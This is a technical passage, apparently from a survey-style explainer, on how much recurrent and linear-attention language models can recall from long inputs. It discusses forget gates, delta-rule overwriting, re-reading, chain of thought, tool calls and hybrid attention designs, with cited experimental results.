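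If the tokens are not independent, the individual amounts can add up to more than $M$. When a text repeats one token a thousand times, the 15 or so bits that identify the token describe all thousand positions. Ordinary text lies somewhere between this case and a random string.

The strict limit is very high. The illustrative 24-layer model from the first section has about 108 million bits in its states and buffers, enough for 7 million random tokens of 15 bits each. The input would have to reach 72 million tokens before the average fell to 1.5 bits per token, a tenth of each token's information.

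A single layer with 131,072 numbers in its state can learn to retrieve only about 3,600 key-value pairs. If a text contains 36,000 pairs, the layer can retrieve at most 10% of them on average.

The layer has to leave out most pairs to reach even 10% recall. Under Koren and colleagues' recall formula, a linear-attention layer that stored all 36,000 pairs with equal strength would recall only about 0.4% of them, because all the other pairs would interfere with each answer. The formula is somewhat pessimistic, but an overloaded layer clearly does better if it favours some pairs.

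### How a forget gate fades old tokens

A forget gate weakens older tokens more than recent ones. By position $t$, the contribution of token $i$ has been multiplied by every gate value after position $i$. If the gate has a constant value $a$, the product is $a^{t-i}$. A gate of 0.99 halves a token's strength every 69 steps and leaves 0.004% of it after 1,000. A gate of 0.999 halves it every 693 steps and leaves 37% after 1,000.

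After an old key-value pair fades, it is hard to recover because newer pairs are much stronger. The shrinking alone does little harm, since the layer could scale the answer back up. Because old pairs are weaker, they also interfere less with answers about new ones.

The recall formula can show both effects if each pair's interference shrinks along with its strength. Suppose one head with a 128 by 128 matrix stores a random pair at each of 4,000 steps, with a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens. The formula then gives these approximate figures:

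| Gate value | Recall of the newest pair | 100 steps back | 1,000 steps back | Pairs recalled in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | over 99.9% | 98% | 0% | 155 |
| 0.999 | 92% | 84% | 5% | 420 |
| 1 (no forgetting) | 4% | 4% | 4% | 170 |

With no forgetting, every pair has the same low chance of being recalled correctly. A gate of 0.999 more than doubles the number of correct answers by discarding most pairs older than about 1,000 steps. A gate of 0.99 erases old pairs so quickly that much of the matrix's capacity is unused.

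A gate that depends on the input can stay near 1 while the layer processes filler tokens. But the gate's values multiply across steps, so a single value near zero erases the earlier information it controls, even if all its earlier values were near 1.

Training can produce layers that forget almost nothing. In the single-layer copying experiment with 4,096 random tokens, Lindqvist and Orvieto calculated half-lives from the average logarithm of the gates. The half-lives exceeded a billion tokens for Gated DeltaNet and were mostly around 200,000 tokens for gated linear attention with one factor per head.

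In the models with a separate factor for each row, many rows forgot rapidly. Setting all the factors to 1 after training didn't restore the lost memory, and it lowered copying accuracy from 66.8% to 58.4% in gated linear attention and from 48.5% to 0.4% in Kimi Delta Attention. The rest of each layer had evidently adapted to the rapid forgetting, so those rows weren't useful as long-term memory without further training.

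### What the delta rule overwrites

The delta rule can erase old tokens without any forget gate. When a layer writes a value under a new key $k$, it also removes part of what it stored under an earlier key $k_i$. If both keys have length 1, the share of the old value that the query $k_i$ still returns is

$$1 - \beta\,(k^\top k_i)^2$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the write. A perpendicular key removes nothing, and an identical key with $\beta = 1$ removes everything.

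The squared overlap between two random keys with $N$ entries averages $1/N$, so the average share of an earlier write that remains after $n$ more writes is $(1 - \beta/N)^n$. With 128 entries, 1,000 writes leave only 0.04% if $\beta = 1$ and 46% if $\beta = 0.1$. On unrelated keys, the delta rule therefore acts much like a forget gate whose strength depends on the $\beta$ the layer has learned.

Lindqvist and Orvieto found this bias toward recent tokens in small trained layers. DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, which all use the delta rule, copied the last 16 tokens of a random string 1.41 times as accurately as the first 16. For plain linear attention and gated linear attention with one factor per row, the ratio was 0.88, so they copied the earliest tokens more accurately. Overall, the two groups copied about equally well, so the update rule mainly changed which tokens the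 layer kept.

The larger layers, with 4,096 tokens to copy, showed a milder version of the same preference:

| Model | First eighth of the string | Last eighth |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 87.6% | 92.9% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 85.3% | 90.6% |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 44.9% | 52.3% |
| Gated linear attention, one factor per row | 65.9% | 67.7% |

The delta rule is the likely cause of the preference in the first two rows. Decay can't explain it, because DeltaNet has no forget gate and Gated DeltaNet's gate was practically 1. But a full overwrite at every step would have erased the first eighth almost completely, so these layers probably learned weak writes, well-separated keys or both. The figures come from one training run per model.

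### Position effects in pretrained models

In pretrained language models, recent tokens don't always have an advantage over earlier ones. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested four transformers and three models with recurrent layers (a Mamba with 130 million parameters, Falcon-Mamba with 7 billion and RecurrentGemma with 9 billion). They filled the prompts with random tokens and averaged over hundreds or thousands of prompts, so differences between positions couldn't come from the meaning of the text.

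In the first test, one token (the anchor) appeared up to 40 times, each time followed by ten random tokens, and then once more at the end. A model that looks up the anchor should give extra probability to the tokens that came right after its earlier appearances. All seven models did this, but Falcon-Mamba favoured early appearances, RecurrentGemma favoured those at both ends of the prompt, and Mistral, a transformer, favoured late ones. No pattern consistently separated the transformers from the others.

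The probabilities were tiny, around 0.02% in Falcon-Mamba with 40 repetitions. Because 40 different tokens had followed the anchor and each was an equally good answer, these low probabilities aren't evidence of forgetting.

The second test had only one right answer. Bajaj and colleagues placed five short episodes in the prompt, with 200 random tokens between them. Each episode consisted of its own cue, the shared anchor and its own target. The prompt ended with one of the cues and the anchor, and the model had to predict the matching target. The transformers and RecurrentGemma usually ranked the right target first. Mamba and Falcon-Mamba did so less reliably, particularly when the matching episode was near the end of the prompt.

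Simple decay would produce the opposite result, with the latest episode the easiest to recall, so age alone doesn't determine what these two models retrieve. The RecurrentGemma result is weaker evidence about fixed-size states, because the model also has attention over a window of recent tokens long enough to cover these prompts.

The researchers then looked for the parts of the recurrent models that this kind of recall depends on. They first switched off the 5% of channels that contributed most to predicting the right tokens. This cut the recall signal by 98% in Mamba and 93% in Falcon-Mamba, while switching off the same number of random channels cut it by 6% and 11%. Earlier tokens seem to reach the prediction through a small part of the network. The exact percentages are unreliable, though, since switching off a random 1% of Mamba's channels nearly doubled the signal.

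### Putting the question first

A recurrent model needs far less memory if the question comes before the text instead of after it. Jelassi and colleagues compared the two orders in 2024 with a task they call n-gram lookup. The model receives a string and a short sequence of tokens taken from it, and has to output the tokens that follow that sequence in the string.

In tests of small models trained on strings of up to 30 tokens, the order of the input affected how well the recurrent models handled longer strings. When the short sequence came after the string, they did badly on longer strings, while the transformers lost little accuracy up to 100 tokens. When the short sequence came first, the recurrent models kept perfect accuracy on longer strings, matching the transformer with Hard-ALiBi and beating transformers with two other position encodings.

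Memory size can't be the whole explanation, because storing 100 random letters takes only about 470 bits. Searching for a known sequence is also a simpler procedure to learn, and it works the same way at any length.

Pretrained models benefit less from having the question first. The 8-billion-parameter Mamba models of Waleffe and colleagues still made mistakes in the phone-book test when the name came before the phone book. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) investigated why, using one of those models (a Mamba-2) and a 7.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 trained mainly on code. Most of their experiments used phone books of 150 entries for the first model and 400 for the second.

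Each phone number had ten digits, or about 33 bits, while the state in each layer of these models holds about a million values. Adding the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled the first model's accuracy on long phone books. The model already had the name, and the added word contained no part of the phone number, so it only marked the entry as important as the model read it.

This matters because of how Mamba-2 decides what to store. For each token, each head computes a positive number $\Delta_t$, which appears twice in the update:

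$$h_t = e^{\Delta_t A}\, h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t x_t$$

Here $h$ is the state, $x_t$ is the input, $B_t$ determines where in the state the input goes, and $A$ is a negative number. A larger $\Delta_t$ writes the new token more strongly and fades more of what came before, so a small $\Delta_t$ leaves the state mostly unchanged. To keep a phone number, the layer needs a large $\Delta_t$ on the number's digits and a small $\Delta_t$ on the entries that follow.

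Yarden and colleagues changed these values directly. They ran the model with the word "target", recorded $\Delta_t$ for the ten digits of the right number, and inserted those values into a second run without the word. Accuracy rose nearly to the first run's level. Inserting the smaller values from the second run into the first lowered accuracy to the second run's level. Multiplying the original values by a large enough constant made the model almost perfect, and shrinking them brought accuracy close to zero.

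The model could therefore store and retrieve the number if it wrote the ten digits strongly enough. To find out why it didn't, the researchers trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, to predict from the model's internal numbers whether a digit belonged to the right entry. With the word "target", the probes could identify these digits after one or two layers. Without it, their accuracy levelled off only after nearly ten layers, and the values of $\Delta_t$ took several more layers to reflect the difference.

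Inserting the better values into more and more layers, from the bottom up, showed that the early-to-middle layers mattered most. Some of these layers set $\Delta_t$ before it could reflect that the entry was relevant, so they wrote the number too weakly.

The n-gram experiment shows that small models trained on lookup can learn to detect relevance in time. Yarden and colleagues leave open whether the delay in large models comes mainly from ordinary training or from computing $\Delta_t$ from a single token's vector. They tested only Mamba-2 and an artificial task, so other recurrent layers may behave differently.

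### Predictable text is easier to keep

Shuffling the words of a passage makes it much harder to predict, and so to compress. When Jelassi and colleagues shuffled the web passages in their copying test, Mamba lost more accuracy than the Pythia transformers, and even the largest Mamba copied none of the 300-token shuffled passages without error.

A full state can't explain this failure either, since 300 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 carry at most 4,700 bits. More likely, Mamba learned during pretraining to store ordinary text efficiently, in a way that worked poorly on unusual sequences.

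Copying tests depend on the model's ability to follow the prompt. Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, avoided this dependence by trying to reconstruct the text from the model's state. They ran a pretrained Mamba on a passage, without changing its weights, and copied its recurrent states and convolution buffers into a second Mamba, the decoder, which they trained to write out the original passage.

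Each reconstruction's score, from 0 to 100, measures its word overlap with the original. The 130-million-parameter Mamba scored 98.6 for passages of 4 tokens, 85.0 for 128 tokens and 66.6 for 256. Larger models generally did better, although the 790-million-parameter model beat the 1.4-billion-parameter one at some lengths.

The reconstructions left out some kinds of words much more often than others. In newspaper text, the smallest model left out 50.8% of the numbers and the largest left out 22.7%. Among names, those of organisations were left out most often, at 35.8% and 12.3%. At 256 tokens, the smallest model scored 69.7 on web pages, 41.6 on mathematics problems and 0.5 on random sequences of numbers.

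One reason Mamba loses some tokens more often than others may be that they are rarer in the training text. In a sample of the Pile, each distinct number appeared 14 times on average, while each distinct determiner (a word such as "the" or "this") appeared about 16,000 times. Determiners had the lowest omission rate. Mamba also lost more tokens from passages that were harder for it to predict. The smallest model scored 59.7 on tweets in African American Vernacular English and 65.3 on matching tweets in standard American English.

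Hossain and colleagues also report that the reconstructions omitted tokens from the start of a passage up to six times as often as tokens from the end. But they cite a graph whose caption describes more errors at later positions, so the direction of the effect is uncertain.

The size of the state is again an unlikely cause, because the smallest Mamba has about 590,000 numbers in its states, while 256 tokens carry at most 4,000 bits. Either the model hadn't learned to keep these details, or the decoder couldn't recover them.

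### Lost, unread or outweighed

To recall a token, a model has to store it, keep it distinguishable from everything else in the state, and query the state correctly. A failure at any of these steps gives the same wrong answer, but more detailed experiments can show which step failed.

| Explanation | What the state contains | What an experiment would show |
|---|---|---|
| The token is lost | Nothing that distinguishes it from other tokens | Changing the token in the text leaves the final state the same, so no prompt or decoder can recover it |
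| The token is unread | Enough to identify it | A different prompt or a decoder recovers it from the same state |
| Other associations outweigh the token | A trace weaker than the interference | The right answer gains probability without winning, and recall improves when the text contains fewer competing pairs |

Loss is the hardest of these to establish. The counting bound proves that some different texts must end in the same state once they are long enough, but it doesn't identify which tokens a particular model has lost. If changing one token left the final state exactly the same, that would show the token was lost, but real states nearly always differ at least slightly.

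Whether such a small difference matters depends partly on the number format. With a gate of 0.99, a pair stored 1,000 steps ago has 0.004% of its original strength. If the state uses 16-bit numbers and also holds newer pairs, this is smaller than the rounding error, so the pair is effectively lost. With 32-bit numbers, a trace could remain, but the newer pairs would outweigh it.

Information that the state holds but the model doesn't retrieve is easier to demonstrate. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's TriviaQA test with substituted answers, replacing the usual prompt with the document's exact words raised Kimi Delta Attention's accuracy from 14.4% to 60.3%. Both prompts came after the document, so the state was identical when the model reached them. In at least 45% of the documents, then, the state contained the answer but the usual prompt didn't retrieve it. For the other failures, the experiment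 doesn't show whether the answer was missing or a better prompt would have found it.

Linear attention leaves much of the state unread at any single step. A query to a head with 16,384 numbers in its matrix returns only 128 numbers. Anything stored under a key perpendicular to that query has no effect on the head's output. A token can therefore be in the state without influencing the next word, though it may affect a later prediction.

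Waleffe and colleagues observed partly correct phone numbers, which fit a weak trace, since a model that had lost the whole number would get each digit right only about one time in ten. These results don't prove there was a weak trace, because the model could also have kept some digits perfectly and lost the rest. Removing other entries from the phone book after the model had read it would be a cleaner test, but the state doesn't store entries separately, so nobody can delete just one.

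Yarden and colleagues checked more directly whether the model was failing to store the answer or failing to read it. They replaced the phone numbers with 20 professions and trained probes to identify the right person's profession from the state after the model had read that person's entry. The probes did better, and succeeded in earlier layers, when the word "target" came before the entry. This agrees with the gate experiments that the model wrote the answer too weakly without that word.

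A probe may find information that the model never uses, and a linear probe may miss information stored in a more complicated form. Yarden and colleagues therefore treat the probe results as correlations and change $\Delta_t$ to establish the cause.

A failed reconstruction is also ambiguous, because the decoder may cause some of the omissions, as Hossain and colleagues acknowledge. Their method reproduces known effects of text length and model size, but a decoder that made more mistakes on longer texts could also produce the length effect. Their decoder is itself a recurrent model that updates the copied state with every word it writes, so it may lose parts of the passage while reconstructing it. It also learned from ordinary text, so the score of 0.5 on random numbers is weak evidence that the state contained nothing about them. A successful reconstruction of text that the decoder couldn't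 have guessed is much stronger evidence of what the state contained, because the information must have come from the state.

Fine-tuning that restores recall also doesn't show whether the model originally failed to write the information to its state or failed to read it back, because fine-tuning changes how the model does both.

Another approach measures how much of its state a model uses, without reconstructing any text. *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size* (2025) takes such a measure from dynamical systems theory. For linear attention, the products $q_t^\top k_i$ form a table with a row for each later position and a column for each earlier one. The effective state-size is the rank of this table, meaning the number of linearly independent rows. It counts the independent ways in which the earlier tokens affect the later outputs. It can't exceed the number of entries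 in a key, but it can be much lower. If the keys span only ten dimensions, for example, the effective state-size is at most 10, even if the state matrix has 128 rows.

The effective state size correlated strongly with performance on a wide range of synthetic tasks. In language models, how it changed as the model read a text mattered for recalling repeated word pairs. This makes it useful for detecting idle memory, but it doesn't identify which tokens the state has kept. A low value can mean the layer wrote very little, or its later queries never reached what it had written.

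## What lets a recurrent model recall more than its state holds?

A recurrent model can answer exact questions about a text much larger than its state if it can go back to the text after it has seen the question. The lower bounds assume that the model reads the text once and then answers from its state alone. Rereading the text, searching it with a tool and adding a few attention layers all break that assumption, because each relies on a record that grows with the text. Writing out intermediate steps doesn't, because the model computes those steps from the same state.

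The record can take very little space. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes two bytes as text, while the illustrative 24-layer transformer needs 192 KiB to cache it, about 98,000 times as much. A million tokens of text take 2 MB. Finding the right passage and passing it through the model again requires far more resources than storing it.

### Why a second reading needs less memory

In the INDEX problem, Alice's message has to be long only because she doesn't know which bit Bob wants. If Bob speaks first, he can specify a position in a million-bit string with 20 bits, and Alice can reply with the bit at that position.

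If a recurrent model reads the text, then the question, then the text again, its state only has to hold the question when the second reading begins. The model can then pick out the answer on reaching it, as it can when the question comes before the text.

Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024), in *Just read twice*, worked out how much memory this saves when there are many questions. They used set disjointness, in which a model reads a set A, then a set B, and decides whether they share any element. If A is 7, 11, 17, 16, 4, 6, 9 and B is 8, 1, 5, 6, they share the 6. A model that reads the sets once must keep all seven elements of A, because any of them could appear in B. If it read B first, it would need to keep only B's four elements. Recall has the same structure, with the keys in the text as A and the queries as B.

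With a second reading, the order stops mattering. The model can keep B from the first reading and check each element of A against it in the second. If the prompt contains the input $p$ times, the state still needs a number of bits at least of the order of

$$\frac{\min(|A|, |B|)}{p}$$

Arora and colleagues proved this bound and also proved that a slightly modified Based model can solve the problem with memory proportional to the size of the smaller set. This saves a lot of memory when there are ten questions about a million facts, but the saving becomes small as the number of questions approaches a million. Repetition doesn't help gated convolutions, because their bound still grows with the larger set.

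The researchers also trained Based models to find the shared element of two sets with up to 1,024 elements each. The models did better when the shorter set came first, and the difference tended to be larger for small states. A version that could see the whole input at once was less sensitive to the order.

### Repeating the prompt

Pretrained models can process their input twice without any change to their weights. The prompt contains the document and the question, then repeats both, and the model answers after the second copy. Arora and colleagues tested this on six recall tasks, including SWDE and FDA, with inputs of up to about 1,000 tokens before repetition. The table gives average accuracy for some of the models.

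| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | One reading | Two readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.3 billion | 50 billion | 47.8% | 57.8% |
| Based | 1.3 billion | 50 billion | 40.3% | 51.8% |
| Mamba | 1.3 billion | 50 billion | 34.7% | 46.5% |
| Mamba-2 | 2.7 billion | 300 billion | 48.9% | 58.8% |

The average gain is 11.3 points for the 14 recurrent models in their results. They report 11.0 points over 16 recurrent models, but two of the 16 are transformers.

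The transformers gained nearly as much as the recurrent models, so a second reading left most of the gap between them. Mamba was 13.1 points behind the transformer with one reading and 11.3 points behind with two. The transformer's cache already held every token after the first reading, so its gain must have another cause. The model may be taking the question into account as it processes the second copy of the document, which would help recurrent models too. The gains also varied by task, and on TriviaQA the largest Mamba lost 2.3 points.

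Repeating the prompt doubles the time needed to read it. For 16 prompts of 32,768 tokens on an H100, Based's linear attention took 4.5 milliseconds for one reading and 9.0 for two. FlashAttention-2, a fast implementation of softmax attention, took 107.8 milliseconds for one reading, about 12 times as long as Based took for two. At 2,048 tokens, softmax attention was slightly faster, taking 0.5 milliseconds compared with 0.6 for two readings with Based. The accuracy tests used prompts of about 2,048 tokens, so the 11-point gain and the large speed advantage were measured at different prompt lengths.

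### An encoder that sees the whole prompt

Arora and colleagues also built a model, JRT-RNN, that gets a similar benefit without repeating the prompt. Each layer adds up the keys and values of the first 1,024 tokens before it computes any outputs. Even the first token's output can then reflect a question at the end of the prompt, as can the keys and values the next layer computes from that output.

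The layer uses separate keys and values for this encoding step (marked $e$) and for ordinary left-to-right processing (marked $d$). For a prompt of $M$ tokens, generation starts from the state

$$S_M = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \left(\phi(k_i^e)\, v_i^{e\top} + \phi(k_i^d)\, v_i^{d\top}\right)$$

where $\phi$ is Based's feature map. This state is the same size as before. The model can choose what to store in the light of any question in the prompt, but the usual bounds still apply to questions that arrive later.

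With 1.3 billion parameters and 50 billion training tokens, JRT-RNN averaged 49.5% on the recall tasks, compared with 51.4% for a transformer and 42.6% for Based. Part of its gain over Based came from repeating the input. When a document had 512 tokens, the researchers filled the rest of the encoder's window with a second copy. Replacing that copy with blank padding lowered accuracy on FDA from 86.7% to 75.8%. On FDA documents of 2,000 tokens, which don't fit in the window, JRT-RNN scored 55.2%, compared with 36.1% for Based and 79.7% for the transformer.

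The encoder adds little to the reading time, which rose from 4.5 to 5.6 milliseconds in the test with long prompts. Training is less efficient, because the model can't learn to predict the next token in a region where it already sees that token. Arora and colleagues trained it to fill in masked tokens there instead. JRT-RNN was worse than ordinary recurrent models at predicting rare word pairs that it had to have learned in training, which Arora and colleagues attribute to its being trained on fewer predictions.

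### Why writing out steps isn't enough

Language models often solve harder problems when they write out intermediate steps before answering, a method known as chain of thought. In *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024) proved that this method can't make up for a small recurrent state when the task requires exact retrieval from a long input.

The theorem assumes very little about the recurrent model:

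- For an input of $n$ tokens, the state has $o(n)$ bits, meaning that its size grows more slowly than the input.
- The update and the readout can be any functions.
- The chain of thought starts after the input and can be of any length.

For long enough inputs, no such model can always give the token at a requested position, give the token that follows a given key, complete an n-gram from the input, or decide whether a token occurs more than a given number of times. A transformer of constant size can do all four, using numbers with on the order of $\log n$ bits. Here too, "constant size" excludes the transformer's growing cache.

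The proof adds one step to the argument in which Alice sends Bob the model's state. Before reading off the answer, Bob runs the model to generate a chain of thought of any length. He needs nothing more from Alice to do this, because each generated token depends only on the state and the query, so her message would still be too short to solve INDEX.

A recurrent model can't use the written steps as extra memory because, unlike a transformer, it can't reread a note it wrote a thousand tokens ago. It has only what its state has kept of that note.

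The same limit affects problems that don't look like retrieval. Wen and colleagues studied the task of deciding whether a graph, given as a list of edges, is a tree, meaning that exactly one path connects every two nodes. Alice builds a graph with two hubs and one node for each of her bits. She connects a node to the first hub if its bit is 0 and to the second if it is 1. Bob then adds an edge between two neighbouring nodes, $k$ and $k+1$. If their bits differ, the edge joins the two halves into a tree. If their bits are equal, it creates a loop and the halves stay separate. A model that always recognises trees would therefore let Bob compare any two neighbouring bits, so its state needs about as many bits as there are nodes.

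Chain of thought does help recurrent models with computation. Wen and colleagues proved, under an assumption from complexity theory, that a constant-size recurrent model can solve some problems only if it writes out its steps before answering. The steps give the model more time to process the information it has kept.

### What a search command or one attention layer adds

Wen and colleagues then gave the recurrent model a way to search its own context, either through a command that finds text matching a pattern or through a single attention layer on top. With either addition and a chain of thought, a simple linear RNN can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can finish in polynomial time. (A Turing machine is an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape.)

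In the proof, the recurrent state holds only the machine's internal state and its position on the tape, which takes on the order of $\log n$ bits. Whenever the machine changes a symbol, the model writes the position and the new symbol into the text. To read that position later, the model searches the text for its most recent entry. This is consistent with the lower bound because the search gives the model information about the input that didn't pass through its state.

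Whether a search tool helps depends on the kind of search it can do. Suppose the tool can only return the token that follows a given token, and every second token of the input is the same filler symbol. Searching for any other token then returns the filler, which doesn't help the model find the token at a given position. Wen and colleagues proved that a recurrent model with a small state still can't solve INDEX with this tool.

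They also trained small Mamba models and transformers to decide whether a graph with 16 to 64 nodes is a tree. Neither learned to do so without a chain of thought. With one, Mamba's accuracy fell sharply as the graphs grew, while the transformers consistently did better. With search commands, every model was nearly perfect, and a Mamba with one attention layer performed about as well as a transformer. These results agree with the theorem but don't demonstrate the memory limit. For 64 nodes, the proof requires only about 61 bits, which fit in two 32-bit numbers, so Mamba's difficulty was probably in learning the task.

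A test on ordinary text gave a similar ranking. Wen and colleagues used questions from HotpotQA that require two Wikipedia paragraphs, and kept 350 that all the models answered correctly from those two paragraphs alone. As they mixed in up to six other paragraphs, a Mamba model lost the most accuracy, and a hybrid with four attention layers did much better. When the two useful paragraphs always came last, every model's accuracy stayed stable, so the length of the text alone didn't cause the errors.

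### External memory through tools

*To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2026) studies recurrent models that can repeatedly call tools, such as a search command. It first establishes a limit on models that can't, by extending the counting bound for copying to any task whose number of likely outputs keeps growing with the size of the problem.

Let $N_\alpha$ be the size of the smallest set of outputs that contains the right answer with probability at least $\alpha$. For a model with $|\mathcal{S}|$ possible states,

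$$\text{if } N_\alpha > |\mathcal{S}|, \quad \text{then } P(\text{correct}) < \alpha$$

For example, the sum of two random $n$-digit numbers has more possible values as $n$ grows. For any fixed state size, the model's accuracy on such sums eventually falls below any chosen level. Chain of thought doesn't change this, and neither does a single tool call before the output begins, because the tool's reply has to pass through the state.

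The bound no longer holds if the model can call the tool while it writes its answer, because each call can bring in new information. Malach and colleagues proved that repeated calls are enough for any computable task, given suitable training data. Their tool is a memory with a pointer. The model can move the pointer left or right and read or write one symbol at a time.

The training examples are complete records of a Turing machine solving the task. Each step lists the machine's internal state, the symbol it reads, the symbol it writes and its next move. A simple learner collects these steps in a table. The machine has a limited number of state-symbol combinations, so after enough examples the table covers nearly every case, and the model can handle inputs far longer than those in training. However, producing the records requires knowing the algorithm, and the learner in the proof matches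 strings instead of training a network by gradient descent.

Malach and colleagues used ordinary training to teach models to imitate step-by-step solutions with tool calls, then tested them on larger problems. A Mamba model trained on sums of numbers with up to 5 digits added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. With no tool, or only one call, models showed little or no improvement beyond their training length. The table shows the largest problem size at which each model scored at least 5%, and its accuracy at that size.

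| Task | Largest size in training | Mamba | LSTM | Transformer (Pythia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by one digit | 10 digits | 1,000 (100%) | 500 (100%) | 20 (79%) |
| Multiplying by two digits | 10 digits | 1,000 (100%) | 100 (100%) | 14 (12%) |
| Evaluating a logical graph | 10 nodes | 1,000 (98%) | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (5%) |
| Tower of Hanoi | 8 disks | 12 (49%) | 8 (100%) | 8 (100%) |

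In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so 8 disks take 255 moves and 12 take 4,095. The results on this puzzle are the best of several training runs.

The recurrent models did better than the transformers because they handled unfamiliar lengths better. In the arithmetic tasks, the tool returns one token at a time, so a model needs to remember very little between steps. A transformer that attended only to a window of recent tokens also had a fixed-size memory, but it did about as badly as the full transformer. A Mamba with some attention layers did about as well on addition as one without.

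Malach and colleagues also tried a programming task that required passing a variable through a chain of functions spread over many files. They fine-tuned a Mamba and a Pythia transformer, each with 1.4 billion parameters, on about 100,000 solutions from each of three agents, with at most 16 files. The transformer did better on small projects when both models imitated a language-model agent. On larger projects, Mamba kept more of its accuracy if it had learned from agents that repeatedly ran commands and edited files. It failed on large projects when it had learned to print every file first and then write all the changes at once, which requires it to hold the whole project in its state.

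### Why a few attention layers restore recall

A hybrid model replaces some of its recurrent layers with softmax attention over the whole text. The attention layers add a key-value cache, so the bounds for fixed-size states no longer apply. Wen and colleagues proved that one such layer can be enough for exact lookup. The recurrent layers below it can prepare the keys, as the first layer does in the two-layer copying transformer. A small attention window like the one in Based can't retrieve distant tokens, because they are no longer in the window.

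If every fourth layer of the illustrative 24-layer model uses attention, the hybrid's cache grows by 48 KiB per token, a quarter of the transformer's 192 KiB. After 4,096 tokens, the six attention layers have a cache of 192 MiB and the 18 recurrent layers have 9 MiB of state. The cache still grows linearly with the number of tokens, reaching 48 GiB after a million.

Several recent models use about this proportion. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced a hybrid in *Kimi Linear* with roughly three Kimi Delta Attention layers for each attention layer. The survey *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) reports that they found this ratio gave the best balance of accuracy and efficiency. Qwen3.5 alternates three Gated DeltaNet layers with one attention layer (*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, 2026). Ring-2.5-1T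 has seven linear-attention layers for each attention layer (*Prefill-as-a-Service*, 2026).

Ordinary benchmarks are a poor guide to how many attention layers a model needs for recall. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compares models with no attention layers to hybrids whose ratio of recurrent to attention layers ranges from 24 to 1 down to 3 to 1. At 340 million parameters, the best average on six common benchmarks came at 6 to 1 for some types of recurrent layer, at 24 to 1 for another, and with no attention layers for Gated DeltaNet.

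### Recall in current hybrids

Developers often measure long-text recall with RULER, a set of synthetic tests that includes needle-in-a-haystack searches. *Kimi Linear* reports scores at 128,000 tokens of 84.3 for the Kimi hybrid, 81.3 for a model with attention in every layer and 80.5 for a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet. A hybrid can therefore match full attention on this benchmark, and changing the recurrent layer affected the score about as much as switching between a hybrid and a transformer.

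*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a 7-billion-parameter hybrid with the transformer Olmo 3. Three quarters of Olmo 3's layers attend only to a window of 4,096 tokens, and the hybrid replaces these with Gated DeltaNet layers. The table gives RULER scores after training on long texts. YaRN and DroPE adapt a model to longer inputs, YaRN by adjusting the rotary position encoding and DroPE by removing it.

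| Model | Method | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | YaRN | 95.8 | 83.2 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid | YaRN | 92.8 | 90.0 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid | DroPE | 92.2 | 88.4 | 85.0 |

At 64,000 tokens, the hybrid leads Olmo 3 by 6.0 points when both models use the same method, rather than the 14.1 points that Merrill and colleagues emphasise. Olmo 3 is also a weaker baseline at that length than a transformer with full attention in every layer, because most of its layers attend only to text within their windows. At 4,000 tokens, where the windows cover nearly the whole text, the hybrid is 3 points behind.

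The recurrent layers in a hybrid can also track repeated changes, an ability that attention lacks. Merrill and colleagues studied a task where a program stores a long list of bits, assigns positions in the list to five variables, swaps the variables' values many times and then looks up the bit at the position one variable holds. In a hybrid, Gated DeltaNet layers can track the swaps and an attention layer can fetch the bit. A recurrent model alone runs out of memory for the list, and a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't track arbitrarily many swaps if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true. In their tests of small trained models, only the hybrid stayed accurate as the list and the number of swaps grew. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves a related advantage for hybrids that write out their steps, without relying on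 the conjecture.

### What the remaining cache costs

Kimi K3, a larger model, has 69 linear-attention layers and 24 attention layers. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) estimates that Kimi K3 needs about 24 GiB of cache for a million tokens, about 107 times less than a model of the same size with ordinary attention in all 93 layers. Using attention in only 24 layers accounts for a factor of 3.9, and the rest comes from storing a short compressed vector for each token instead of full keys and values. The length of that vector is an assumption, because Kimi K3's developers haven't published it.

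*Kimi Linear* reports that its hybrid generated tokens up to 6.3 times as fast as full attention in tests with up to a million tokens. But *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) found that the remaining full-attention layers still take most of a hybrid's generation time in long texts, and also limit how many requests a server can handle at once.

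### Memory, computation and reliability compared

For a text of 32,768 tokens, the 24-layer model would need the following memory with each method. The full transformer would need 6 GiB.

| Method | Memory | Extra computation | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading twice | 12 MiB of state, 64 KiB of text | Another reading of the whole text | The model still misses the answer |
| Writing out steps | 12 MiB of state | One model step per written token | The state has already lost the detail |
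| Calling a tool | 12 MiB of state, 64 KiB of text | Several written tokens per lookup | One wrong command spoils the result |
| Hybrid, 3 to 1 | 9 MiB of state, 1.5 GiB of cache | A search of the cache for every new token | Attention picks the wrong token |

Reading twice suits a single question about a document. Each later question may require another reading, because the model selected what to keep based only on the earlier question. Reading twice was also the least reliable way of going back to the text in these experiments. The best recurrent model still got about 41% of the answers wrong after two readings.

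Tools take less compute when a model needs a few details from a very long text, since it doesn't have to process the rest again. They can return those details exactly, but the model has to know when to search and what to search for. Small error rates also add up over many calls. If each of 5,000 calls has a 99.99% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is only 61%.

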